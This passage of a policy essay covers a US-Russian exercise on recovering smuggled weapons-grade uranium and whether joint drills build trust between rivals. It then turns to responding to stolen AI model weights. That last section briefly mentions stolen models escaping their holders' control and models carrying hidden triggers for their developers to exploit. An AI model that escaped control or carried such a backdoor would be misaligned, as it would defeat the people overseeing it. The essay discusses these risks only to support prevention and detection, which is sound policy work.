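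That is less reassuring than it looks. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the figure is mainly used to set how often inspectors must visit, though people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, where the IAEA uses 8. Moore gives no American figure for uranium, but the difference for plutonium shows how much the amount needed depends on who is building the weapon. Nunn and Ivanov judged that one of the shipments was too small for a weapon but that several might be enough.

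The seized uranium was no longer a danger, so the concern was how much had got through. If the first two suspects were right about two earlier shipments, and the Navy had caught one of them, 6 kilograms of uranium-235 were still missing. If the Navy had caught a different shipment, 12 kilograms were missing. Neither amount reaches a significant quantity. But the second pair of suspects also spoke of earlier shipments, and the published script doesn't say how many, so nobody could put an upper limit on the total. An unknown supplier might also have more to sell. The participants therefore treated the uranium's origin as the most important question. Until they knew it, they could not cut off the supply and had little to guide a search for other shipments.

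Time was also short. In the script, two weeks passed without a firm answer about the source. The IAEA estimates that turning HEU metal into bomb components takes about seven to ten days, not counting transport or final assembly. That assumes all the necessary workshops exist and the process has been practised on dummy material, so a terrorist group would very probably need longer.

The smugglers' claims in the exercise turned out to be implausible, but real investigators rarely learn enough to judge such claims. *Steps to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2013) counts about twenty seizures of weapons-grade material over the previous twenty years. In many of them, the people involved claimed to be carrying a sample from a larger stock, as Khintsagov did in Tbilisi. In all but one, the international community still did not know most of the basic facts, such as who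 had stolen the material, where they had stolen it and who was to receive it. Sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but without those facts investigators cannot safely ignore their claims.

### Telling the president

The American team would have told its president about the seizure immediately. The Russian team expected the security services to handle the matter until they understood the threat better, and one member warned that relations between the presidents could be "devalued" if the matter turned out not to need their attention. The Americans also wanted their president to telephone his Russian counterpart, who might not yet have heard about the seizure.

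One Russian suggested that only uranium enriched to 90 percent would trigger a report to the president. This would be a poor trigger because, as the participants noted, customs officers in either country might be unable to measure enrichment accurately in the field, so the decision would have to wait for laboratory results. Uranium below the threshold can also be nearly as dangerous, since 8 kilograms at 75 percent contain only 1.2 kilograms less uranium-235 than 8 kilograms at 90 percent.

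The two governments would also have put different kinds of officials in charge. The American president's national security adviser would have run the response from the White House. In Russia, the National Anti-Terrorist Committee would have run it, under the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB). The FSB, the foreign intelligence service, Rosatom and the customs service would each have dealt with their own American counterparts. Russia might also have asked its military alliance with Tajikistan and four other former Soviet republics to tighten border controls. Either arrangement could work, but an American official who didn't know the Russian one could lose hours looking for someone with the authority to answer.

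This failure seems the easiest to fix, since each side needs only an up-to-date description of the other's chain of command. The participants had produced most of such a description by the end of the day.

### Trading samples

On the first day, Russia held the uranium, the suspects and nearly all the information. The American team wanted a sample of the uranium, the technical data and details about the suspects, such as their nationalities. It did not intend to take the Russian results on trust, and one American said, "We would be suspicious of the political and technical data."

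The Russians had a practical reason to share samples. The United States still enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces uranium gas through porous barriers, so American scientists were better placed to trace material made that way. But one Russian said, "If Russia shares its samples, it should get similar samples from the United States," and he wanted the same rule for answers to technical questions.

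On the first day the Americans could not have met that demand, because they had no sample to give. The Navy's scripted seizure gave them one on the second day. In a real case, one side may never have a sample. Only Georgia had the powder in the Tbilisi affair, so a strict exchange of sample for sample would have been impossible. A rule for real cases would have to let the side without material offer something else in return, such as production records or a full copy of its laboratory's results.

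Laboratories need to exchange samples as well as results because they may measure slightly differently. Suppose a Russian laboratory finds that its sample is 75.2 percent uranium-235, and an American laboratory gets 75.0 percent for the other. The uranium may come from two batches, or the Russian instrument may read 0.2 points high. If both laboratories measure both samples, they can tell which explanation is right. If the Russian instrument reads high, it will give 75.2 percent for both samples and the American one will give 75.0 percent for both, which shows that the samples match. In practice the scientists would also compare impurities, which can show how a plant made the uranium, but the same problem arises.

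The participants expected the analysis to take at least several days, including preparing and delivering the samples. Finding the source could take weeks. The Russians were confident they could tell whether the uranium was Russian, because they had the necessary data for all four of their enrichment plants and had done this before with material seized abroad. Tracing uranium from a third country would be much harder, partly because no reference collection exists for some countries.

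So each laboratory could most easily tell whether the uranium came from its own country. Unfortunately, a rival has the most reason to doubt a finding of "it isn't ours." Such a finding still has some value, since the Russian experts in the Tbilisi case did conclude that the uranium could have been Russian. But in a crisis the Americans would have been very unlikely to accept that finding from Russia without measuring a sample themselves.

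Some of the groundwork already existed. The participants recalled that the United States had previously sent samples to Russia for analysis through the FSB. An international group of specialists held practice analyses for laboratories, though Russia did not take part. The Russian team knew that Russian law allowed it to share a few grams, but it did not know whether American law allowed the same. Lawyers could answer such a question in an ordinary week, which is a good reason to ask it before a theft.

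### Journalists and leaks

The Americans expected tighter border checks to draw questions from journalists at once, and they wanted an early statement, probably from the president. The Russians cared less about this, and at one point questioned whether the situation after two weeks was a crisis. An American participant recalled that Japan's government had lost public confidence after the Fukushima nuclear accident two months earlier. "If this were real, we would have completely lost control of the information flow," one participant said of the exercise.

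Both teams liked the idea of a joint statement, possibly from the two presidents. They also agreed they should inform the IAEA, but perhaps not immediately, because one participant thought the news would probably leak from there. In the script, the news leaked to the American media before the IAEA was involved.

### The duty to help and the right to keep secrets

Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), requires states to assist any state that asks for help recovering stolen nuclear material. They must do so "to the maximum feasible extent" and in accordance with their own law. They must also warn other states that appear to be concerned, exchange information with them as appropriate and ensure that stolen material is returned.

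But the article leaves the means of cooperation to the states, and the participants found those means missing. Article 6 also lets a state withhold information if its law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the state's security. How a country enriches uranium for weapons is among its most closely guarded secrets. The duty to share is therefore weakest for the information that would help most in tracing uranium from a weapons programme.

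Article 5 may not have applied, because the convention covers material "used for peaceful purposes" and the fictional uranium most likely came from a weapons programme. A lawyer could argue that uranium in a smuggler's hands no longer serves a military purpose, and that nobody could have known its origin at first. But then the two governments would have been relying on a duty that might disappear once the laboratories reported where the uranium came from. The Nuclear Threat Initiative mentions the limit to peaceful material in its legal appendix but does not discuss its effect on this case.

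The secrecy rules in the two countries' civil nuclear agreement were stricter still. Such a treaty is called a 123 Agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that sets out its requirements. This one came into force on 11 January 2011, four months before the exercise, and does not permit the transfer of Restricted Data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The text of the agreement, which the U.S. Department of Energy has published, defines Restricted Data as data on three subjects:

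- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons
- the production of special fissionable material, a legal category that includes plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Scientists who trace uranium need to know how different plants produce it, so some of their best evidence may fall under the second heading.

The Department of Energy can declassify such data, but its procedures take time. The Atomic Energy Act also allows the president to authorise sharing Restricted Data with another country if a 123 Agreement provides for it, but the agreement with Russia prohibited it. The participants therefore expected that the president would have to step in personally, and they knew of no guidelines for his decision. One remarked that he "would need to see all the options and risks first".

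The agreement protected Russian state secrets in the same way. But Russia's National Anti-Terrorist Committee, which would have led the response, also had the authority to declassify them. On paper, then, the Russians were slower to involve their president but had a shorter process for releasing secrets.

Some of this law has changed since 2011, when the original convention still governed relations between the two countries because Russia had ratified a 2005 amendment and the United States had not. The United States ratified the amendment in 2015, and it came into force in 2016. It had 138 parties by April 2025. Under the amended text, states must be able to locate missing material quickly and, where appropriate, recover it. They must also prepare and exercise plans for a theft, as far as is reasonable and practicable. These are national plans, and the amendment does not oblige states to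 exercise them together. A state that receives confidential information may now pass it on only with the sender's consent, which might ease the fear of leaks a little.

The amendment is also a step backwards for a case like the fictional one, because it explicitly excludes material "used or retained for military purposes". The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism may fill part of this gap, since it is not confined to civilian material. The United States had signed it by 2011 but ratified it only in 2015. It requires states to exchange information to prevent and investigate nuclear terrorism, but it contains the same exception for secrets.

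The ban on transferring Restricted Data could last much longer. The fact sheet *U.S.-Russia Agreement for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation (123 Agreement)* gives the agreement a 30-year term, which would end in 2041. Cancelling it early would not obviously make these transfers legal, because American law allows them only under an agreement that permits them.

### What one friendly day can prove

The organisers scripted several of the most important events. Russia warned the United States, the presidents set up a joint group within a day, the public panicked and the laboratories failed to identify the source. None of this is evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. The participants' statements about their own governments are evidence, because most of them knew those governments from the inside, though their knowledge may have been a few years old. The statements are most convincing where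 participants admitted weaknesses on their own side that they had no motive to invent, such as the Russian delay in telling the president and the American confusion over Restricted Data.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative called the barriers "significant but removable". "Significant" is well supported, but "removable" is a hope, because the participants described the barriers without removing any. The organisation also campaigns for this kind of cooperation, so it had a reason to present the problems as serious and fixable. The missing contact lists and sample procedures probably were fixable, but a written procedure would only have limited the damage from suspicion of the other side's data.

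The scenario also made the United States the target. The organisers acknowledged that this alone could explain why the Americans treated the seizures as a crisis and the Russians did not. They could have tested this with a second round in which the smugglers named Moscow as the target, as the Vigilant Eagle pilots did by flying their exercise in both directions. Without that round, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from national habit and how much from only one side being in danger.

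An earlier exercise went more smoothly. In 2010 senior officers from both countries attended two programmes at Harvard, where they practised intercepting terrorist nuclear bombs bound for the United States or Russia. Bunn and colleagues report that the officers agreed on the urgency of the threat and drew up joint action plans. The more likely reason for the difference seems to be that agreeing on a plan is easier than saying who will hand over which sample on the second day, though it may be that serving officers cooperate better than retired officials.

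The largest gap in the evidence comes from the political setting, which probably led the exercise to understate the obstacles to cooperation. The facilitators told the participants to assume good relations between the two countries and no election dominating foreign policy in either. Even so, the Americans were suspicious of Russian data and the Russians demanded equal treatment. Both problems would almost certainly be worse if relations were hostile. Giving Russia nuclear secrets would also do an American president more political harm, and each government would find it easier to invoke the national security exception in Article 6.

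Others would hold up less well. The participants thought that the existing law was largely adequate and mainly lacked operating procedures. But a quarrel can disrupt agreements between rivals, as had already happened once with the 123 Agreement. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Cooperation Means Business* recounts that the two countries first signed it in 2008 and the Bush administration withdrew it from Congress after Russia's war with Georgia. President Obama resubmitted it in 2010. The different chains of command might also matter less in a hostile year, because the two governments would communicate less anyway. Laboratory work would take just as long, though getting a sample might take longer.

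In a real case, Russia's warning would be the most doubtful part. The script had Russia tell the United States on the first day about the first seizure, which led the Navy to find the second shipment. The warning achieved more than any other act of cooperation in the exercise, but it was the only one the participants did not have to negotiate.

However, Bunn and colleagues point out that cooperation on nuclear security continued throughout the 2008 war, even as the 123 Agreement stalled. Programmes already under way, with staff who knew each other, apparently survived a crisis that stopped a new agreement. If that pattern is general, it is a reason to set up the procedures while relations are good. But the evidence comes from one short war, and the later collapse of cooperation shows that the pattern had limits.

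### What the participants asked for, and what they got

The Nuclear Threat Initiative made these main recommendations:

- **A permanent task force.** Departments from both governments would work out operating agreements and hold regular exercises for serving officials. A joint working group on nuclear energy and security already existed and could house it.
- **A forensics group.** Specialists would develop and practise procedures for exchanging samples and data. Scientists from both countries would also analyse nuclear material together, so that each side had more confidence in the other's methods.
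- **Faster analysis.** Both countries would speed up research into identifying the source of nuclear material.
- **Common rules for public statements.** The two governments would agree when to inform the public and what they wanted to achieve by it.

Regular official exercises were the most valuable of these, because they would have corrected the main weaknesses of the one-day Moscow exercise. Serving officials would have had to use their real powers, and repeating the exercises would have shown whether a new procedure worked.

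Two years later, Bunn and colleagues took up the idea. *US and Russian experts issue new study* (2013) describes their work as the result of a nearly three-year partnership between Harvard's Belfer Center and an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They proposed three subgroups under the existing working group. The first would draw up a programme of practical steps within six months, for the two presidents to approve. The second would coordinate the response to a credible threat, meet twice a year and plan exercises. The third would write rules for sharing forensic information and apply them to material that police had already seized.

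The study was not an independent check on the Moscow findings. General Viktor Yesin, who co-wrote it, and the American general Eugene Habiger, one of the retired officers who wrote its foreword, had both taken part in the Moscow exercise. Their agreement shows that experienced people in both countries supported the recommendations, but it adds little new evidence that the recommendations would work.

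The proposal to work on old seizures was the best addition. It would have given both laboratories real material and a real question without the pressure of a crisis. The uranium seized in Tbilisi in 2006 was an obvious candidate. If the two sides had agreed on samples and deadlines and Russia had still not helped to trace that uranium, it would have been much harder to blame poor procedure.

The governments did less. In June 2012 Presidents Obama and Putin promised to "redouble" their efforts against nuclear smuggling and terrorism. Yet by the time the study appeared, an agreement on exchanges about warhead safety and security had expired, as had the main agreement behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, which ended in June 2013 and was replaced by one that allowed less work inside Russia. The U.S. Department of Energy and Rosatom did sign an agreement in September 2013 to expand joint nuclear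 research, with their weapons laboratories contributing expertise on peaceful uses. It could have brought the scientists together, but it covered research, not stolen uranium.

In 2013, Bunn and colleagues complained that the two countries still had not developed joint structures to prepare practical procedures for a crisis. They recommended much the same thing as the task force that the participants in Moscow had asked for, and relations were then still good enough to try it.

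## Do joint exercises make rivals trust each other?

Trust between rivals can mean believing that the other side is competent, that it will follow an agreed procedure, or that it means well. An exercise can give good evidence of competence and some evidence that a rival follows procedures, but it gives very little evidence of good intentions.

### What an exercise can show

Competence is easiest to judge, because a guest can watch the crews work. The Americans at Accident 2002 saw Russian crews put out a fire around a warhead container and pull a truck from a lake. A guest's opinion can also fall, as when the Russians at F. E. Warren saw the laser equipment fail. In both cases the guest should somewhat discount what it sees, since the host chooses the scenario and can rehearse it.

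To learn whether a rival follows a procedure, a government has to rely on that rival for something and see what happens. In the Vigilant Eagle flights, the air forces relied on each other to take over the airliner at an agreed point, so each round tested whether they would do so.

Checks can partly substitute for trust. Matthew Bunn, who advised the White House on nuclear security cooperation with Russia in the 1990s, describes one in his chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021). The Americans wanted proof that Russia had installed the fences and sensors they had paid for at warhead storage sites they could not enter. The two sides therefore kept a camera in a jointly sealed box some distance from the site. At each audit they opened the box, and a Russian officer took the camera in and photographed the equipment. If the equipment was indoors, the Americans would often give the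 Russians a unique object to include in the picture, to prove that the picture was new. This check did not require the Americans to judge Russian motives.

Good intentions are much harder to show, because a hostile state also has reason to behave well in a drill. It gives up little by doing so and gets to observe its rival. Suppose an officer thinks a rival is equally likely to mean well or ill. A well-meaning rival would follow the script every time, and an ill-meaning one nine times in ten. One clean exercise then raises the officer's confidence that the rival means well from 50 percent to about 53 percent (1 ÷ 1.9). Five clean exercises raise it to about 63 percent, and that generously assumes each is an independent test.

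Now suppose the officer is equally unsure whether a crew is competent, and an incompetent crew would get the truck out of the lake only three times in ten. If a competent crew always succeeds, one success raises the officer's belief that the crew is competent to 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same exercise can reduce one doubt and barely affect another. To learn about a rival's intentions, the officer would need to see it do something a hostile state would refuse to do, such as hand over a uranium sample that embarrasses it, and exercises seldom require this.

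### The case that trust opened the door

Moon, who watched Accident 2002 for the American aid programme, believes trust made the programme's success possible. He points out that the invitation came from years of technical work on warhead security, not from a summit.

Bunn describes a similar case involving nuclear material. From 1991 to 1993 Russia would not let Americans into any building that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even a civilian one. The first joint plan covered only two areas with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. Then Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed that American and Russian laboratories work together directly. He had already met his Russian counterparts through scientific exchanges. By December 1994 the laboratories had a demonstration security system running in a Moscow building that contained enough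 uranium for a bomb.

The institute that owned the building invited Russian naval officers to see the system, and the navy asked to join. By 1996 the Americans were helping to protect its reactor fuel. In September 1998 Byron Gardner, who led the American team, met Admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar and, without permission, suggested extending the work to the navy's nuclear weapons. Yurasov thought the idea too sensitive to discuss by telephone or email, but promised to email a one-word answer. He later wrote "da", or yes. Other branches of the Russian forces saw the results and wanted to cooperate too.

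Trust also seems to have helped Americans and Russians work together in a third country, Kazakhstan, though Moon's hope that they might respond together to an accident in North Korea came to nothing. Soviet experiments had left plutonium in tunnels and metal containers at Kazakhstan's Semipalatinsk test site, where scavengers were digging for scrap metal. Only the Russians knew exactly what was there, and some of it could reveal how they designed weapons. Hecker asked his Russian colleagues about it in 1998. Bunn thinks they would hardly have taken the personal risk of helping if they had not already known and trusted him. In the mid-2000s, after several smaller projects, the Russians disclosed that about 100 kilograms of plutonium in even more sensitive forms still needed attention. Experts from the three countries finished the work in 2012.

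This is better evidence than any drill, because the plutonium was real and the Russians gave up real secrets. But the work took 14 years from Hecker's visit, and a search for stolen uranium might have to succeed in days. Like Moon, Bunn worked on the cooperation and wants more of it, so his explanation of why it succeeded calls for some caution.

### The case that good relations came first

Rivals may train together only once they are already getting along. Moon's own account supplies some evidence for this. By 2002 the United States and Russia had signed a treaty cutting their strategic weapons, and the NATO-Russia Council was new. It was one of the better years for relations between the two countries, although the United States was also withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

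Governments adjust exercises to suit their diplomacy. For example, two allies, the United States and South Korea, suspended their "Team Spirit" drills in 1992 and from 1994 to 1996 while they dealt with North Korea over its nuclear programme, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *One Piece of a Larger Puzzle*.

Money is a third explanation. Russian officials became less willing to admit Americans once the large projects were finished and only small ones remained. Bunn writes that they saw access without money as just "nuclear tourism".

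The cleanest test would be to choose at random which agencies train with a rival and then compare how well the two groups cooperate with it in a real emergency, but no government will do that. A more practical test is to compare agencies of the same government over the same period. If good relations between the governments explain all the cooperation, the agencies should start and stop cooperating with the rival at the same time. If trust matters, those with a history of joint work should start sooner and continue longer.

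The Russian navy's decision in 1998 comes close to such a test. The Pentagon had agreed with Russia's main warhead-guarding force in 1997 on a "quick fix" for 50 storage sites, but much of the equipment sat in warehouses for years while the two sides argued about access. The navy, which had worked with Gardner's team for about two years, approved work on its own warheads. Both forces served the same president, so the state of US-Russian relations cannot explain the difference. But the navy had volunteered and may have been more willing from the start, which weakens the comparison.

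The work at Semipalatinsk is also evidence that trust mattered, since the experts finished it while the work inside Russia was becoming more contentious. But cooperation sped up in 2005 after Presidents Bush and Putin ordered it to, and nearly all of it stopped in 2014 despite two decades of friendships. Most plausibly, personal trust affected how far the work went while both governments allowed it, but could not keep it going when one of them wanted to stop.

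The trust also did not spread far beyond the people who had met. Some Russian lawmakers believed that an American purchase of their surplus bomb uranium was a plot to disarm Russia, and some American lawmakers believed that Russia was spending the aid on new weapons. The US Department of Energy did much of the damage to trust after 1997. Its new managers refused to pay for work at any site that Americans could not enter, although their predecessors had agreed to accept photographs and records instead of visits at the most sensitive sites. The refusal broke a promise to the Russian experts who had argued at home that the Americans would be reliable partners. Work at Russia's warhead assembly plants ended and never resumed.

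The trust came from years of installing equipment and settling arguments. The Accident 2002 exercise was one result of it, so none of this is direct evidence about whether exercises build trust. Moon reports that shortly after the exercise, Russia agreed to visits to its storage sites, but he does not claim the exercise was the reason.

### What the statistical studies measure

Political scientists have compared large numbers of joint military exercises, though usually to ask whether they cause or prevent wars with outsiders. *Deterrence and Restraint* (Kuo and Blankenship 2022) uses exercises from 1973 to 2003, when a new one began every 8.9 days on average. It studies ordered pairs of states, so Georgia's behaviour towards Russia counts separately from Russia's towards Georgia. Quarrelsome states may also train more, which could make exercises look dangerous when they are not. The model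 therefore first estimates what leads one state to start a conflict with another, and then whether exercises make the conflict escalate.

They found that exercises in general do not escalate conflicts, and that exercises with allies make escalation less likely. They argue this is because an alliance restrains its members while the exercise deters their enemies. Without an alliance, an exercise could embolden a state. They cite Georgia, which took part in a 16-country exercise called "Sea Breeze" a month before its 2008 war with Russia.

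Researchers who study Korea disagree about whether exercises provoke the state they are aimed at. Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, argue that American and South Korean drills provoke threats and hostile acts from North Korea and do not deter it. D'Orazio, in *War Games*, compared the dates of the drills with a computer-coded record of events and found no systematic escalation around them, whether the drills were large or small. CSIS's *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?* describes North Korea firing two missiles a few hours before one set of drills began. But North Korea also fires missiles at other times, so a few launches close to drills don't show whether the drills caused them.

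In *Military Statecraft and the Use of Multinational Exercises in World Politics* (2021), Wolfley asks why major powers train with states that are not their allies. He ran regressions on more than a thousand exercises from 1980 to 2016 and used software to classify the language describing them. He found that major powers turned more often to exercises meant to change a relationship rather than threaten anyone when it became less obvious who their friends and enemies were. This explains why governments hold such exercises but not whether they work, and Wolfley concedes in *Military Power Reimagined* (2021) that their success is often hard to measure.

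Most of this research therefore concerns allies and the enemies they train against, not rivals who train with each other. "Not allied" is also a much wider category than "rival", since it includes pairs such as Brazil and Norway, which are not rivals. The data of Kuo and Blankenship end in 2003, the year before the NATO-Russia demonstrations began. Kuo and Blankenship and the researchers on Korea try to measure how exercises affect threats and clashes, and even a perfect study of that kind would not show whether a laboratory in Moscow had become more willing to share a sample.

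A few cases do involve states with serious disputes. Park (2022) found that Southeast Asian officials, including some from countries that have territorial disputes with China, describe their exercises with it as a way to build trust and reduce the risk of conflict. This is good evidence of the officials' aims, but it doesn't show that the exercises achieve them. India and China held a series of exercises called "Hand in Hand", which Wolfley uses as a case study in his book, but their soldiers still fought a deadly clash on the disputed border in 2020. The exercises may have made other clashes less likely, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

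### How the American and Russian work ended

The cooperation was declining well before the crisis that stopped it. By the late 2000s, Russia could pay for its own security, the most urgent repairs were complete, and the Russian security services had gained influence. Many Russians, particularly those who had not taken part, resented Russia being treated as a weak country that needed American help.

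In October 2012 Russia indicated that it did not want to renew the main agreement behind Cooperative Threat Reduction. American negotiators tried to turn the aid programme into an exchange between equals, but the agreement lapsed in June 2013. Russia signed few new contracts under the narrower agreement that replaced it. Later that year even the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that had been one of the cooperation's strongest supporters, concluded that American-assisted security work in Russia "must come to an end" because it had achieved its goals.

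After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions halted a small nuclear energy cooperation programme that Russia valued. Later that year, Russia responded by suspending nearly all of the nuclear security work, which was important to the United States. Some cooperation survived with the Russian nuclear regulator and a handful of institutes, and the two countries kept returning Russian-made uranium from third countries. Russia also signalled that it would discuss nuclear security again if the United States resumed the energy work. Bunn calls the sanctions on nuclear energy a mistake. They probably were, but Russia had wanted to do so little in 2013 that lifting them might not have revived much cooperation.

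Some joint projects continued despite the hostility. Defense One's *The US and Russia Should Never Have Stopped Cooperating* (2017) notes that NASA was still paying Russia to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. The United States clearly needed Russian help because it had no spacecraft of its own to take them there. Neither government seems to have felt such a need in nuclear security.

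Russia meanwhile found another partner in China, and in 2018 it invited 3,000 Chinese soldiers to "Vostok", one of its largest exercises. Moon says the invitation alarmed Washington. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), Wolfley treats it as a sign that relations between Russia and China were warming, which again suggests the exercise was more a result of trust than a source of it.

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism lasted longer. The United States and Russia became its co-chairs again in 2015, a year after the break over Crimea, and NTI lists workshops or exercises in every year up to 2019. In June 2019 President Putin sent its members a message of support "despite a difficult global situation", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019). In 2022 the partnership paused all official meetings "until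 further notice", and NTI's record, which runs to April 2026, lists none since. The partnership depended on the two chairs agreeing, even to admit a new member.

### What contact remains

The American and Russian armed forces kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine to prevent accidental clashes. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restart high-level military talks, which had stopped around the time of the 2022 invasion. The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports that the announcement came on the day New START expired. That treaty was the last one limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and it had also provided for inspections.

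Talk of new agreements picked up in the autumn. In September the Kremlin said arms control talks were "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In October President Trump said the United States was discussing denuclearisation with Russia and China. In November The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, ahead of a planned summit in Shenzhen. These contacts concern war and weapons, and there is no public sign that Washington and Moscow have resumed joint exercises against nuclear theft.

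### What critics say it costs

The most serious risk is that a guest at a realistic exercise learns how quickly the host's forces arrive and what equipment they bring, and could use that knowledge later or pass it on. Russia's security services worried about this more as the number of American visitors grew. Russian experts also visited nearly all the major American weapons facilities, but mutual access does not make the secrets less valuable.

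Hosts can limit what they reveal. Russia held Accident 2002 in a field and left the recapture of the warhead out of the film. Bunn adds that experts can discuss how to find weaknesses in a security system without identifying any real site. These precautions work, but the more a host hides, the less its guest can learn about the host's competence.

Some American officials objected that they had nothing to learn from the Russians. Moon believes this attitude may have prevented a lasting arrangement for the two countries to take part in each other's exercises. It was hard to defend after 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the American Y-12 nuclear site. Russia sent a diplomatic note about poor American security and offered to send experts to advise. The note may have been partly a taunt, but the weakness was real. The Americans had also already considered this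 threat, since the Air Force had told General Valynkin 12 years before the break-in that protesters were the more likely threat.

The last objection is that skills fade when drills stop. Bunn observes that most nuclear guards will only ever hear alarms that are tests or false, and that they naturally start to assume every alarm is. But each country can keep its own guards alert without a rival's help, and Moon writes that Russia's warhead guards hold a large exercise every other year. The skills that do depend on the rival, such as knowing whom to call and whose word to rely on, disappear as people retire or change jobs.

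The record since 2014 suggests that such skills can be worth building even if another political crisis follows, because some kinds of cooperation outlast others. Work that required Americans to visit secret Russian sites stopped almost at once, while the Global Initiative's workshops continued for several years and the emergency line stayed open even during a war. Rivals who expect to quarrel would probably do better to begin with arrangements that are cheap to maintain and reveal little.

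## Can stolen model weights be recovered?

Seizing stolen uranium takes it away from the thief, but a thief who loses a drive of stolen model weights may have another copy. Even if responders deleted every copy, nobody could be certain that none remained. Responders can still limit who uses the model and for how long. How much this helps depends on what the model can do and how much computing power it needs.

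Stolen weights are also easy to move because the file is small. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 4.4 hours. Khintsagov carried his uranium in a jacket pocket, and a drive holding the weights would fit in one too.

Investigators can sometimes tell when they have recovered all of the stolen uranium, for example when a plant is missing 8 kilograms and the police find 8 kilograms that match its records. In the Tbilisi case nobody established how much was missing, but the amount was fixed. Stolen weights have no fixed total, because the thief can make more copies during the search. But unlike a robbed plant, the owner of the weights still has the original, so it can study what the thief has.

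### The argument for prevention

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worked through a theft of this kind for the US government. In their scenario, an American company has built a model that can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed. The company intends to pause further work until it has better safeguards. US intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments know about the model. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to try to build more powerful ones. Wasil and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe if the foreign power loses control of what it builds, or if it keeps control and attacks other countries.

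They argue that a government has few options once the weights have spread, because the weights cannot be "unreleased" and any response may need the agreement of everyone who holds a copy. Most of the preparation should therefore go into prevention, such as stricter security at data centres or moving the most dangerous research into a national laboratory. They also recommend regular emergency drills. Their theft scenario covers detection and prevention but has no plan for the hours after a theft, although another of their scenarios sets out steps for the first 48 hours after the government detects signs of runaway AI progress.

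Later work mostly supports the case for prevention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly released ones, potentially without any of the safeguards, and AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The report also records no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There was therefore no public example of a response to learn from.

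In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China had growing reasons to steal American AI. Leading models had begun to give an advantage in cybersecurity, and because outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, China could learn what the model could do only by stealing it. He also gave reasons China might hold back. Chinese developers compete mainly on low cost and wide use, and their government may fear relying on foreign technology, including models with hidden triggers that the original developer could exploit.

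Wasil and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about secret theft. Their word "unreleased" better describes a public leak, where the weights appear on a website and there is nobody to negotiate with. A government that steals a model to get ahead has good reason to keep it from everyone else, so the copies may stay few and under one authority. Getting every holder to agree would then mean negotiating with that one government, which is at least conceivable, even though it stole the weights.

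### Confirming the theft

A response would have six steps: confirm the theft, identify a suspect model, find where it runs, get its hosting or computing power withdrawn, have it deleted, and prepare defences against what it can do. Work on the defences should start without waiting for the other steps.

Even detecting a theft is harder with model weights than with uranium. A plant can discover missing uranium by weighing its stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer has to find traces of the copying in its own records or hear of it from someone else. It may learn only that an intruder reached the weights, not whether the intruder copied them to an outside system.

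Other parties may hold the missing evidence. If the developer stores its weights with a cloud company, that company has its own records of data transfers. A competitor may have noticed the same intruder, and a foreign government may see somebody offering the model for sale. The developer needs these parties to share what they know quickly, and for that they need to know that the developer is looking.

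That requires the developer to admit a breach, which it may prefer not to do. Lohn points out that state laws in California and New York contain only generic requirements for incident reporting. He suggests that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to require AI companies to report breaches, though he says it is short of staff after layoffs. He also suggests that developers would benefit from sharing information with one another and with the intelligence agencies.

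### Matching a suspect model to the original

The next step is to show that a suspect model derives from the stolen one, which research on model fingerprinting has made much more feasible since 2024. White-box tests require access to the suspect model's weights or internal workings, while black-box tests need only its answers, so anyone who can use its chat service can run them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that black-box tests are less reliable because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, while its weights don't change.

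*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box test for whether a suspect model derives from an original. The test takes the openings of four programming problems and makes four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters. Each model answers all 20 texts ten times, giving 200 answers per model. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, and the test measures how each misspelling shifts the answers. It then subtracts each model's average shift, which reveals little about the effect of a particular misspelling. If the same misspellings still shift both models' answers in similar directions, the suspect probably derives from the original.

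The black-box test was evaluated on LeaFBench, a benchmark with 13 source models and 149 test models, some derived from the sources and some unrelated. With the threshold set so that at most 1 percent of unrelated pairs caused a false alarm, the test caught about 40 percent of the derived pairs. No other black-box test compared caught more.

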